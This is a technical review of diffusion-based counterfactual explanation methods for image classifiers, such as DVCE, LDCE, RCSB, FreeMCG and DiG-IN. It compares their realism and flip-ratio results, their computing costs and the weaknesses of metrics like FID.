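| Property | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
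| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle but understandable change | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

DVCE scored highest for meaningful features, but below Blended Diffusion for realism and below SVCE for subtlety. Blended Diffusion came last on FID, so the two measures of realism give different rankings. Participants could call an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class, whereas FID compared the images with photographs of the target classes. For example, when the task was to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, Blended Diffusion left the picture essentially unchanged. Eighty per cent of participants found the result realistic, but only 20 per cent found it meaningful.

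This explains the ranking, but raters still judged DVCE's images realistic only about a third of the time, despite the low FID. The study was also small, and the appendix gives two conflicting accounts of how Augustin and colleagues chose the Blended Diffusion images. In one account, they used a single setting that kept the images close to the originals, and in the other, they took the result with the highest confidence out of six.

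### Tests of the cone

For ordinary classifiers, the evidence in the DVCE paper consists mostly of pictures, which show that the method can work but not how often it does. The cone raised Swin's probability for the monarch from 0.47 to 0.98, and the weevil stayed at 0.99 but now showed visible changes. The paper also shows counterfactuals for Swin, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, another accurate network, using eight photographs with two target classes each. In all but one of these 48 results, the target classifier's confidence is at least 0.89. The exception is a lorikeet turned into an African grey parrot, to which EfficientNet gave 0.45. When a mosque was turned into a church or a stupa, a domed Buddhist shrine, the changes for all three networks were mainly to the roof and towers.

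An ablation on ConvNeXt varies the cone's angle from 1° to 50°. At 15° or less, the images often lack features of the target class, while at 30° and above these features appear in every example. On the edge of the cone, the robust classifier's contribution to the scaled gradient is the sine of the angle, which is 0.26 at 15°, 0.5 at 30° and 0.77 at 50°. The target classifier's contribution falls from 0.97 to 0.87 to 0.64 at the same angles. Features of the target class therefore appear reliably only when the robust classifier contributes substantially.

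Väth and colleagues tested the cone systematically, which the original paper did not do. They generated counterfactuals with and without the cone for 300 ImageNet photographs and several target classifiers, then ran other classifiers on the results. The last two columns of the table show the results from the noise-aware classifier by Dhariwal and Nichol. I computed the values without the cone from the published differences.

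| Target classifier | Flip ratio, with cone | Flip ratio, without | Judge sees target class, with cone | Judge sees target class, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 40% | 5% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 45% | 6% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 43% | 6% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 57% | 17% | 2% |
| AlexNet, untrained | 0% | 0% | 22% | 1% |

Without the cone projection, the predictions of ConvNeXt, Swin and AlexNet still change for most images, but the judge classifier almost never predicts the target class. With the projection, it does so in 40 to 45 per cent of cases. The results vary considerably between starting classes, but the pattern is the same with other judges. Swin, for example, classifies 54 per cent of ConvNeXt's counterfactuals as the target class with the projection and 20 per cent without it.

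The cone also raises the flip ratio for ConvNeXt and Swin, even though each step follows their own gradients less closely. Denoising probably removes much of what an ordinary gradient adds, but less of what the robust classifier contributes. SimCLR, which learned its features without labels, is an exception. Väth and colleagues suspect that its gradient often disagrees so strongly with the robust one that a compromise between them isn't useful.

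The starting class and the target class need to be related. When Väth and colleagues used less suitable targets, including food targets for images of animals, ConvNeXt's flip ratio with the cone fell from 95 to 72 per cent and Swin's from 90 to 55. Augustin and colleagues also list dissimilar classes as a cause of failure, along with blurred images, which they attribute to the diffusion model.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) tested DVCE on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet images. DVCE flipped 84.0 per cent of labels with an FID of 23.94. SVCE, applied to a robust ResNet-50, flipped 83.8 per cent with an FID of 22.44. DVCE's large advantage in realism over SVCE on a robust classifier therefore did not carry over to this ordinary one. The two experiments computed FID differently, and Farid and colleagues were testing a rival method,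 but their experiment is closer to DVCE's intended use.

The cone also slows DVCE down, because the method has to load a second classifier and compute its gradient. Augustin and colleagues needed five minutes to generate a batch of six counterfactuals with the cone and three minutes without it.

### Spurious features

Augustin and colleagues used DVCE to look for spurious features, another name for shortcuts. They first reproduced three findings from SVCE on the robust ResNet-50:

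- Counterfactuals for "white shark" contained the bars of a cage, because many training photographs show the cages that protect divers.
- Those for "tench", a freshwater fish, contained human hands and faces. Many of the training photographs show an angler holding the fish.
- Those for "Granny Smith" contained text.

With cone projection, the counterfactuals for ConvNeXt and Swin showed such features only in some cases, and the text on apples did not appear. Both networks were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may have weakened the association, but Augustin and colleagues say confirming this would take more detailed analysis.

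They also found two new examples, which appeared to varying degrees for all three classifiers. Changing an image's label to "bee" produced flowers instead of a bee, since flowers often take up more of the training photographs than the bee does. Counterfactuals for "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, gained a tiger's face. The training images for that class include actual tigers, which have their own class in ImageNet, so this counterfactual exposed an error in the data set.

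For ConvNeXt and Swin, the flowers could come from either classifier, because the robust one was trained on similar photographs and learned the same association. To check whether ConvNeXt relies on flowers, one could show it real photographs of flowers without bees and see whether it classifies them as "bee", much as Jeanneret and colleagues tested the role of cheekbones on real people.

### Which classifier the counterfactual explains

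Farid and colleagues argue that the robust classifier confounds DVCE's explanations, citing the ladybird and butterfly pictures as evidence. Guidance by Swin alone changed almost nothing visible in those pictures, so the visible changes appeared only when the robust classifier was added. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. They say that the supporting model may obscure the target classifier's contribution, and that when the two gradients differ strongly, the counterfactual comes mainly from the robust one.

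This last claim is wrong for a 30° cone if contributions are measured by length, because the target gradient always supplies the larger part. It can still be true of the changes a person sees. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the target gradient (1, 0) is purely adversarial and denoising removes it completely. Only (0, 0.5) remains of the combined push (0.87, 0.5), so the whole visible change comes from the robust classifier.

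The untrained AlexNet in Väth and colleagues' experiment comes close to this case. Its gradient contains no information about the target class, yet the judge identified that class in 22 per cent of its counterfactuals with the cone and 1 per cent without. Väth and colleagues attribute the difference to the robust classifier and recommend rejecting every image that the target classifier doesn't assign to the target class, which would have removed all of the untrained network's results. Rejection is a weaker safeguard for a trained classifier, which may assign an image to the target class because of features that the robust classifier added, even if different features would otherwise have changed its prediction.

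Augustin and colleagues kept the angle at 30°, although wider cones also produced good images, because they wanted to explain the target classifier and not the robust one. They also swapped the robust ResNet-50 for two robust transformers, a different type of network. For a given target classifier, the counterfactuals varied little, about as much as between random seeds, so the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one robust network. All three robust networks could still influence the counterfactuals in the same way, because they went through similar robust training on ImageNet and may have learned much the same visible features.

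The comparison between trained and untrained AlexNets is better evidence that the target classifier matters. Both used the same architecture and the same robust classifier, but the judge saw the target class in 43 per cent of the trained network's counterfactuals and 22 per cent of the untrained one's. The absence of text on the apples also suggests that the target classifier matters, since the robust classifier added text when it was used alone. But at half strength it may have been too weak to produce letters.

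A user still can't tell which of the two classifiers caused a particular change. If a hospital's pneumonia classifier relied only on the text marker and the robust classifier relied on the lungs, DVCE could fade the marker slightly, clear the lungs and flip the label. As with a substitute classifier, the user would have to undo each change separately to find out which one flipped the label.

The hospital would also have to obtain the robust classifier. Farid and colleagues note that it must be trained on very similar data and for a similar task, which is a problem when access to the data is restricted. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that robust models can be hard to train, and suggest looking for another way to remove the noise from an ordinary classifier's gradient.

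## Doing without the robust classifier

Later methods keep the ordinary target classifier and filter its gradient without a robust model. Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (LDCE), by Farid and colleagues, compares the gradient with the diffusion model's class signal. Other methods confine the edit to one region, estimate the gradient from denoised copies of the image, or compute it by backpropagating through the whole generation process. Most of these methods also use a stronger image generator than DVCE, so better images alone don't show that the filter works.

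### LDCE and the consensus rule

Like C-VCE, LDCE runs the diffusion process on an autoencoder's compressed code z of the image. A decoder D turns the final code back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the code of a 256 by 256 pixel image has 4,096 numbers, compared with 196,608 pixel values for the image itself. Farid and colleagues expect working on the code to focus the edit on the image's content and leave fine detail to the decoder.

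Compressing images with an autoencoder doesn't by itself prevent adversarial changes. In their 2023 preprint, Farid and colleagues followed the classifier's gradient in the autoencoder's latent space without a diffusion model, and the changes were imperceptible. Adding the diffusion model made the changes visible, but the images were often blurry and unrealistic.

The consensus rule needs a diffusion model that accepts a class label or a text prompt. As in classifier-free guidance, LDCE runs the denoiser with the target class y and with an empty label ∅. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two noise predictions estimates a class gradient:

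ε_θ(z_t, t, y) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) ≈ −√(1−ᾱ_t) ∇ log p(y | z_t)

The target classifier f supplies a second estimate of the same quantity. LDCE decodes the one-step clean estimate ẑ_0, classifies the resulting image and carries the gradient back to z_t:

c = −√(1−ᾱ_t) ∇ log f(y | D(ẑ_0))

Let d be the difference between the two noise predictions. At every position i of the code, LDCE compares the directions of c and d:

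- if the angle between c_i and d_i is at most γ, it keeps c_i;
- if the angle is larger than γ, it sets c_i to zero.

It then scales the remaining gradient to a fixed length, combines it with the gradient of a distance penalty, and adds the result to the noise prediction made with the empty label. Farid and colleagues tuned the threshold γ by hand, using values between 45° and 50° for photographs of animals, flowers and objects, but 90° for the faces in CelebA-HQ.

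LDCE has two versions. LDCE-cls uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with its class labels. LDCE-txt uses Stable Diffusion with a prompt that names the target class, and needs no further training. Farid and colleagues applied it to four classifiers, for ImageNet, CelebA-HQ, Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers. They warn that general-purpose generators may perform poorly in specialised fields such as medicine, so a hospital would probably have to train a conditional model on its own labelled X-rays.

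The table gives their results for 10,000 ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Method | Flip ratio | FID | FID against separate photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE-cls without consensus | 98.4% | 21.70 | 27.10 |
| LDCE-cls | 83.1% | 14.03 | 19.25 |
| LDCE-txt without consensus | 98.5% | 38.0 | 44.23 |
| LDCE-txt | 84.4% | 21.0 | 26.50 |
| DVCE | 99.6% | 15.1 | 21.14 |

Each version uses the same generator with and without the rule, so the comparison isolates the rule's effect. The rule lowers FID by 35 to 45 per cent but also reduces the flip ratio by 14 to 15 percentage points. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial, but others may have been real changes that the rule suppressed, a risk Farid and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend generating several counterfactuals from different noise, because a feature missing from one may appear in another.

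DVCE's row comes from the final 2024 version of the paper, which replaces the preprint's much less favourable figures. In the revised figures, DVCE's advantage in realism over SVCE carries over to an ordinary classifier. DVCE also comes close to LDCE-cls on FID and flips many more labels.

### Where LDCE's class features come from

Farid and colleagues say that the consensus rule can suppress the target classifier's signal but can't add features, which DVCE's robust classifier can do. When they ran DVCE with the robust classifier alone, the images looked very similar to those from the full method.

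However, selective removal can create a pattern from noise. Suppose the target classifier's gradient points in a random direction at every position. In Stable Diffusion's code, each position has four numbers, and a random direction in four dimensions lies within 50° of the diffusion model's class signal about 12 per cent of the time. LDCE would keep the gradient at those positions, where on average 79 per cent of its length lies along the class signal. The remaining gradient, scaled back to full strength, would push the image towards the target class even though the classifier had contributed no information.

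A trained classifier's gradient is noisy enough for this to matter, though it is not pure noise. Väth and colleagues' test with an untrained classifier would show how much the rule contributes by itself. Running LDCE with only the class signal would be equivalent to the test Farid and colleagues ran on DVCE.

The rule can also hide shortcuts. If a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's text marker, the part of its gradient that would reveal this is at the marker. A prompt for a healthy chest X-ray may produce no matching signal there, and LDCE would then probably remove that part of the gradient. A generator trained on the hospital's own X-rays might have learned the same association and let the marker change, but it might also remove signs of pneumonia from the lungs.

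Farid and colleagues have evidence that LDCE's edits can reveal something about the classifier. ResNet-50 had mistaken some bald eagles for kites, and the counterfactuals that corrected the label gave the birds white heads and tails, which young bald eagles lack. Other counterfactuals suggested that the network confuses painted wooden spoons with maracas and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. On 50 photographs with these characteristics from the internet, the network's error rates were 88, 74 and 48 per cent. Retraining its last layer on half of the photographs greatly reduced the errors on the other half.

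They also noticed that counterfactuals for age added or removed glasses. To check this, they used a separate editing model on 100 portraits. Adding glasses to young people shifted the classifier's output by 7.6 per cent towards "old", and removing them from older people shifted it by 8.7 per cent towards "young".

### Fixing the region in advance

A counterfactual that changes many things at once leaves the reader guessing which of them mattered. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, give the example of a photograph of a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul. The method altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. They propose choosing a region R before generation starts and requiring every pixel outside it to stay the same:

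(1 − R) ⊙ x′ = (1 − R) ⊙ x

Here R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. MaskDiME's mask, by contrast, moves during generation.

With this constraint, the method looks for a change to the head alone that would make the classifier label the image a bulbul. If the label flips, something about the new head was enough to flip it. A doctor could use this to separate the effect of the lungs from that of the hospital's marker by editing each in turn. If the label doesn't flip, the result is harder to interpret, because the method may have missed a change that works.

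A successful edit also doesn't show that the classifier used the edited region for its original decision. Sobieski and colleagues turned a cat into a tiger by changing either its paws or its snout, so neither change was necessary. When they paired ImageNet photographs with random masks covering 10 to 20 per cent of the image, chosen without regard to what the classifier used, the method still flipped 88 to 97 per cent of labels, depending on the pair of classes. They present this as versatility, but it also means that editing almost any region can change the label if the generator can add enough evidence of the target class there.

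Their method, RCSB, fills the region with an inpainting model called I²SB. This model learned from pairs of masked and complete images, and it starts from the masked image instead of pure noise. The surroundings therefore stay clean throughout, which gives the target classifier a more familiar input. RCSB filters the gradient in four further ways:

- It computes the gradient on the one-step clean estimate.
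- It smooths the gradient over successive steps with Adam, a standard optimisation rule.
- It divides every gradient by the length of the first one.
- It starts partway through the process, so some of the region's original content remains.

The region can come from the user, from a segmentation model that finds a named object, or from an attribution map (a heat map of each pixel's influence). For the automatic version, RCSB adds up the attribution scores in small square cells and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover 10 to 30 per cent of the image. Selecting cells gives more compact regions than selecting individual pixels, which tend to be scattered.

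Sobieski and colleagues also replaced I²SB with three other inpainting methods, keeping the automatic regions and adapting the guidance to each method. Each cell gives the flip ratio, then the FID against separate photographs.

| Inpainting method | Zebra or sorrel horse | Cheetah or cougar | Egyptian or Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePaint | 99.3%, 76.0 | 99.0%, 144.2 | 99.5%, 175.2 |
| MCG | 96.0%, 55.6 | 100%, 91.4 | 99.9%, 117.5 |
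| DDRM | 99.6%, 49.4 | 100%, 68.4 | 100%, 73.0 |
| I²SB, 30% of the image | 99.7%, 20.4 | 100%, 39.2 | 100%, 56.3 |

The region and the guidance are enough to flip nearly every label with any of the four generators. Most of the realism seems to come from I²SB. Its lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because Sobieski and colleagues limited the computing time for the other three, and FID gets worse with fewer images. RCSB needs no robust classifier, but it does need an inpainting model trained on similar images.

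### ECED's pruned gradient

ECED, by Luu and colleagues, also fixes the region first. It uses Score-CAM, an attribution method that weights a network's internal feature maps by their effect on a class score. ECED computes the map for the factual class and selects every pixel with a value above 0.5. It then works in three stages:

1. Adjust the code of the background and fine-tune Stable Diffusion's decoder on this one image, for 500 steps, until the background comes back almost unchanged.
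2. Add a little noise to the code and denoise it with a prompt for the target class, changing only the selected region.
3. Classify the decoded image, carry the gradient back to the starting code, set it to zero outside the region and update the code. Repeat from stage 2.

The last two stages resemble ACE's attack through the denoiser, but ECED chooses its mask before the attack. Luu and colleagues call the removal of the background gradient pruning, and prove that the pruned gradient v always lies less than 90° from the full gradient u. Since v is u with some entries set to zero, u·v = ‖v‖², and therefore

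cos θ = ‖v‖ / ‖u‖

If the region contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the angle θ is 60°. A small step along v then improves the classifier's loss half as much as a step of the same length along u. Luu and colleagues argue that the attack therefore needs more rounds, which build up larger changes inside the region.

Pruning selects changes by location, not by kind, so only the denoiser can remove adversarial noise inside the region. ECED denoises from step 5 of 50, which filters as lightly as ACE does. The region also comes from the factual class, so ECED can't add evidence for the target class in parts of the image that the classifier currently ignores.

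With ResNet-50, ECED flipped 98.5 to 100 per cent of labels on the three ImageNet pairs. Its FID against separate photographs was about the same as ACE's for zebras and horses (97.8 against 98.4), but much lower for the two kinds of cat (71.2 against 160.4). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the pruning, because ECED also uses a different generator and a prompt for the target class. The comparison with DVCE is weaker still, because DVCE was explaining a different classifier, Swin. Luu and colleagues measured an FID of 154.9 for DVCE on zebras and horses, while Sobieski and colleagues report 43.9 for the same pair.

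ECED needs the classifier's internal feature maps as well as its gradient, and Luu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion before using it on faces. One counterfactual took about 150 seconds, mainly because each image was optimised separately.

### Samples instead of backpropagation

FreeMCG estimates a filtered gradient without computing the classifier's gradient at all. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, adapted the idea from ensemble Kalman filters, which use the spread of many samples in place of derivatives. FreeMCG makes K noisy copies of the image and cleans each with one use of the denoiser. It then classifies the cleaned copies x⁽ᵏ⁾ and computes

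g = (1/K) Σ_k (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x̄) · w_k

w_k = (f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − f̄) · (e_y − p)

Here x̄ is the average copy, f gives the list of class scores for a copy, and f̄ is the average of these lists over the copies. The list e_y has a 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, and p contains the current class probabilities. The weight w_k is positive for copies that the classifier scores as more like the target class than the average copy, and negative for copies it scores as less like it. The sum therefore moves the image towards copies with positive weights and away from those with negative weights.

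If the copies are close together, the classifier's scores change almost linearly between them. Replacing the score differences by this linear approximation gives

g ≈ C ∇ log p(y | x)

where C is the covariance matrix of the copies. Suppose that the copies of a two-pixel image have a variance of 0.04 in the first pixel and never differ in the second. A classifier gradient of (1, 50), almost all of it adversarial, becomes (0.04, 0). The covariance matrix thus removes directions in which the denoiser produces no variation, and FreeMCG never has to compute the unfiltered gradient.

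The proof assumes that the manifold is locally flat and that every copy lies on it. In practice the copies are one-step estimates, which can lie off the manifold. With Kim and colleagues' usual 100 copies, g is also limited to at most 99 independent directions at each step, however many pixels the image has. A small feature that none of the copies changes won't appear in the explanation.

The covariance can also bring in features that the classifier doesn't use. If two features each have a variance of 1 across the copies and a covariance of 0.5, a classifier gradient of (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5). The counterfactual then changes the second feature because it varies with the first. In one chest X-ray from Kim and colleagues, removing an enlarged heart also made the ribs more distinct. They concluded that the classifier had learned to associate visible ribs with a normal heart. They may be right,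 but the same image could result if heart size and rib contrast vary together in the denoised copies.

For the chest X-ray experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 to recognise five conditions and normal X-rays, and a diffusion model on X-rays from the same collection. They then turned images of disease into normal ones. They ran DVCE without its cone projection because they assumed no robust classifier was available.

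| Method | Flip ratio | Euclidean change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE without the cone | 97.9% | 526 | 23.57 |
| FreeMCG | 99.2% | 1,367 | 42.54 |

FreeMCG flips slightly more labels than DVCE without using gradients, but it changes the image 2.6 times as much and has a much worse FID. Kim and colleagues attribute DVCE's better scores to edits that are closer to adversarial attacks, with little visible change. Their example images support this explanation, but the measurements don't distinguish small meaningful edits from adversarial ones. The experiment also left out the part of DVCE designed to prevent adversarial edits, so it can't show whether FreeMCG is a good substitute for a robust classifier.

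It doesn't fully isolate the gradient estimate either. On X-rays, FreeMCG applied its estimate directly to the image for 18 steps, because this gave more realistic results than guided denoising. With 100 copies per step, this uses the denoiser 1,800 times, about as many as DiME.

FreeMCG had more difficulty with ImageNet, where it flipped 46 per cent of labels in a test on 100 images at its usual settings. Doubling the number of copies to 200 made no difference. Removing the penalty for distance from the original raised the share of flipped labels to 65 per cent but worsened FID from 133 to 251.

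FreeMCG needs an unconditional diffusion model trained on similar images. Kim and colleagues object to LDCE's text prompts because they make the result depend on more than the classifier under study. Leaving out the prompt removes its influence, but the denoiser still determines which features can change together.

### Optimising the whole generation process

DVCE and LDCE give the classifier a one-step estimate, which can be blurry. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) gives it the finished image instead. Since DDIM is deterministic, the finished image is a function of the starting noise z_T and the text inputs at each step. DiG-IN generates an image, computes a loss on it, backpropagates the gradient through the decoder and every denoising step, and adjusts the noise and text inputs. It repeats this until the classifier gives the desired output.

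Every result is thus an output of Stable Diffusion, and the classifier's gradient can affect pixels only through the generator's inputs. Ordinary backpropagation through all the denoising steps would need more memory than a graphics card has, which is why DiME uses a gradient shortcut. DiG-IN instead computes the exact gradient with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed.

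The search needs a starting point close to the factual image. DiG-IN first finds noise and text inputs that reproduce this image, using an automatically generated caption. It then replaces the factual class in the caption with the target class, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach", and keeps the layout by reusing the generator's attention maps. Finally, it optimises the target classifier's log-probability, with a penalty for changes to the background.

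Stable Diffusion has therefore already drawn a cat before the target classifier has any influence. Augustin and colleagues note that this first edit often gets a low probability from the classifier and changes more than necessary, so the later optimisation does contribute. But if the classifier accepts the first cat, we learn little about which of the cat's features the classifier needs. The penalty also discourages edits to the background, where many shortcuts are found, but not to the object.

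In a user study, participants rated 76.0 per cent of DiG-IN's counterfactuals as realistic, compared with 40.4 per cent of DVCE's. They saw meaningful features of the target class in 81.3 per cent of DiG-IN's images and 63.7 per cent of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN's image in 59.5 per cent of cases and DVCE's in 18.1 per cent. Because the study compared complete systems, the preference could be due to DiG-IN's more powerful generator, its prompt for the target class or its mask for the object. DiG-IN needs no robust classifier and no training for a new data set of natural images, but it relies on Stable Diffusion, a captioning model and a segmentation model.

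A related experiment by Augustin and colleagues provides better evidence about classifiers. It uses DiG-IN to search for images that one classifier assigns to a class and another does not. The search maximises the difference between the two classifiers' probabilities for that class, so features that raise both equally do not help. Starting from a picture of a steel arch bridge, it produced a stone bridge that CLIP still classified as a steel arch bridge, while a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet did not. CLIP made the same mistake on real photographs of stone bridges, and it misclassified 14 per cent of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

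## Cost, access to the model and faithfulness compared

The methods differ in the computing, model training and access to the target classifier they require. The table below compares the main ones and includes three new methods. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the target classifier. TIME, from *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), and GCD, from *Global Counterfactual Directions* by Sobieski and Biecek (2024), use no classifier gradients. The counts in the table are for one attempt at the usual settings.

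| Method | Denoiser calls | Backward pass through denoiser | Access to target classifier | Training for a new data set | Training for a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-SCM | 2,000 | No | None; explains its own | Denoiser, noise-aware classifier | Noise-aware classifier |
| C-VCE | 2 per guided step | Not for guidance | None; explains its own | Denoiser with concept head | Denoiser with concept head |
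| DiME | 1,830 | No | Gradients | Denoiser | None |
| FastDiME, MaskDiME | 60 | No | Gradients | Denoiser | None |
| FiRe | Up to 15 | Yes | Gradients | One-step denoiser | None |
| ACE | 255 | Yes | Gradients | Denoiser | None |
| SCE | Two denoising runs per round | Yes | Outputs, to train a copy | Denoiser | Smoothed copy |
| DVCE | 100 | Yes | Gradients | Denoiser, robust classifier | None if the classes are the same |
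| LDCE | 2 per guided step | Yes | Gradients | Conditional denoiser, unless Stable Diffusion suffices | None |
| TIME | 200 to 280 | No | Predicted labels | Text embeddings | Text embeddings for the classes |
| GCD | One inversion, then one full decoding per edit size | No | Scores | Diffusion autoencoder | Small proxy network |

Diff-SCM splits its calls equally between inversion and guided sampling. ACE runs five denoising steps in each of 50 rounds and five more for repainting. TIME goes up and down 25 to 35 noise levels, making four calls at each level in each direction. "None" in the last column means that a new classifier requires no further training, though it may still require different guidance settings.

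### Calls and seconds

A backward pass that computes gradients only for the image takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so DVCE's 100 guided steps take roughly as much as 200 forward passes. The backward pass also takes more memory, which limits how many images fit on a graphics card at once. Guo and colleagues measured MaskDiME's peak memory at about a tenth of that of ACE or RCSB.

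The denoisers also differ in size. Jeanneret and colleagues estimated that one counterfactual takes 98 trillion arithmetic operations with TIME, 279 trillion with ACE and 1,004 trillion with DiME. Dividing by the number of calls gives about 0.35 trillion operations per call for TIME, which works on compressed images, and 0.55 trillion for DiME.

The same comparison gives running times of 45, 62 and 163 seconds. TIME performs a tenth as many operations as DiME but takes more than a quarter as long, so the hardware carried out fewer operations per second for TIME. Similarly, FiRe performs an eighth as many operations as MaskDiME but is only three times as fast.

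Running times from different papers are even harder to compare. DiME took 163 seconds per image here and about 44 seconds when Weng and colleagues timed it on smaller portraits. DVCE with the cone projection took Augustin and colleagues about 50 seconds per image. Väth and colleagues generated 92,400 images with DVCE and simplified versions of it in about two days on four large graphics cards, which is less than two seconds per image. Half of their runs left out the cone projection and half left out the backward pass through the denoiser, but larger batches and more hardware probably account for most of the speedup.

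Some timings also leave out parts of the work. Zeng and colleagues exclude loading and saving images. Jeanneret and colleagues base TIME's 45 seconds on 35 noise levels, which they call the worst case. But an image that fails at the first three settings needs four runs, which total about 1,000 denoiser calls at the settings they used for smiles.

### What FID rewards

FID fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set of images and measures the distance between the two. If there were only one feature, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula would be

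FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose this feature measures stripes, with an average of −1 for horses and +1 for zebras and the same spread in both groups. We run a method that should turn 100 horses into zebras and 100 zebras into horses, then compare all the results with all the originals. A perfect method and one that returns every image unchanged both score 0, because in either case the results still contain 100 of each animal.

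DVCE's cross-over scheme avoids this by comparing counterfactuals only with real images from their target classes. In the example, it compares edited horses with photographs of zebras, so unchanged horses now score 4, horses edited halfway score 1 and perfect zebras score 0.

However, the cross-over scheme also rewards changes that may not be needed to change the classifier's output. If most photographs of zebras show grassland, an image that adds stripes to a horse but keeps its stable scores worse than one that also replaces the stable with grassland. A counterfactual should keep the stable if it doesn't affect that output. The scheme therefore works against closeness to the original image, and it penalises a counterfactual that correctly exposes a shortcut without making the image look like its new class.

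ACE's split version, sFID, deals with a narrower problem. It divides the images at random into two halves, generates counterfactuals from one half and compares them with the originals in the other. It repeats this ten times and averages the scores. Earlier tables in this text list the result as FID against separate photographs. (In the C-VCE paper, Oueslati and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different variant of FID.)

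ACE's repainting stage, which copies original pixels back into the counterfactual, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Jeanneret and colleagues compared ACE with and without this stage for the smile attribute in CelebA-HQ, using absolute differences as the distance penalty.

| Method | Flip ratio | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with repainting | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 |
| ACE without repainting | 95.7% | 26.1 | 36.8 |
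| TIME | 97.1% | 10.98 | 23.8 |

Repainting lowers FID by a factor of eight and sFID by a factor of less than two. On both measures, TIME scores worse than ACE with repainting but better than ACE without it.

Splitting the data means that counterfactuals aren't compared with their own originals, but the pixels they copy still come from real photographs. A method that returned its inputs unchanged would get about the best possible sFID, because one set of real photographs would be compared with another. That method would do badly on the flip ratio, but adversarial examples would do well on it and also get nearly perfect FID and sFID scores. None of these metrics measures whether a person could see what changed.

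### Other classifiers as judges

For their tests that used other classifiers to evaluate the edits, Väth and colleagues took 50 validation photographs from each of six ImageNet classes and edited each photograph towards 11 target classes. They repeated this for seven target classifiers, with and without DVCE's cone projection and with and without the one-step clean estimate.

They recommend four measures: the flip ratio, the share of counterfactuals that each judge assigns to the target class, LPIPS and FID. They reject an older measure, the rate at which the target classifier and a judge agree, because it also counts images that both still assign to the original class.

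The table shows their results for DVCE with both components and closely related classes. The third column gives the lowest and highest shares among the trained judges.

| Target classifier | Flip ratio | Judges see target class | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| Noise-aware classifier | 99% | 36–57% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 | 1.16 |
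| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 0.34 | 3.16 |
| AlexNet, untrained | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

The robust classifier has a lower flip ratio than four of the others, but its counterfactuals convince the judges most often. They also change the image most, as measured by LPIPS. Because the judges reject many of the other classifiers' counterfactuals, Väth and colleagues conclude that most of these classifiers rely on features that aren't essential to the class, and that users should therefore trust them less. But adversarial noise that survived denoising would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the judges' verdicts which explanation is correct.

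The judges can also share the target classifier's mistakes, such as associating flowers with bees, because they learned from the same photographs.

ConvNeXt's low FID may only mean that its counterfactuals differ little from the original images, because Väth and colleagues define FID as a comparison with those images. This would fit ConvNeXt's low LPIPS. Väth and colleagues interpret the low FID as a sign that the counterfactuals fit the target class. Their FID values are also not comparable with those in other papers, because they used 64 features instead of the usual 2,048 and calculated FID on groups of 50 images.

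The evaluation also provides less evidence about DiME than its description suggests. Väth and colleagues describe both DiME and DVCE as starting halfway through the schedule and using a one-step clean estimate, which is true only of DVCE.

More recent comparisons of several methods on the same classifier come mostly from researchers introducing a new method. Zeng and colleagues reran DiME, three versions of FastDiME and MaskDiME against FiRe on the task of removing pacemakers from chest X-rays. The flip ratio was at least 97.7 per cent for every method. The average pixel difference ranged from 0.049 for FiRe to 0.088 for DiME, but the changes in the classifier's confidence were nearly identical, at 0.953 to 0.960. The experiment distinguishes the methods by realism and closeness to the original image, but doesn't test whether they reveal an unknown feature, since the pacemaker was already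 known to be the target.

### Realism and fidelity

Bender and colleagues object to how most of these comparisons rank methods. They argue that an explanation should show how the classifier works, whereas the goal of image editing is image quality. A plain or even ugly image that clearly shows the feature the classifier used is therefore a better explanation than a realistic one that doesn't.

They also object to looking for the smallest possible change. If an expression is on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels may be enough to flip the label. A clear change to the mouth is larger but easier to understand.

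One proposal replaces realism and closeness with three requirements from Swartout and Moore's (1993) work on explaining expert systems. Fidelity requires a plausible change that the classifier responds to strongly. Understandability requires that only a few meaningful features change. Sufficiency requires enough different counterfactuals to show the various reasons for a decision.

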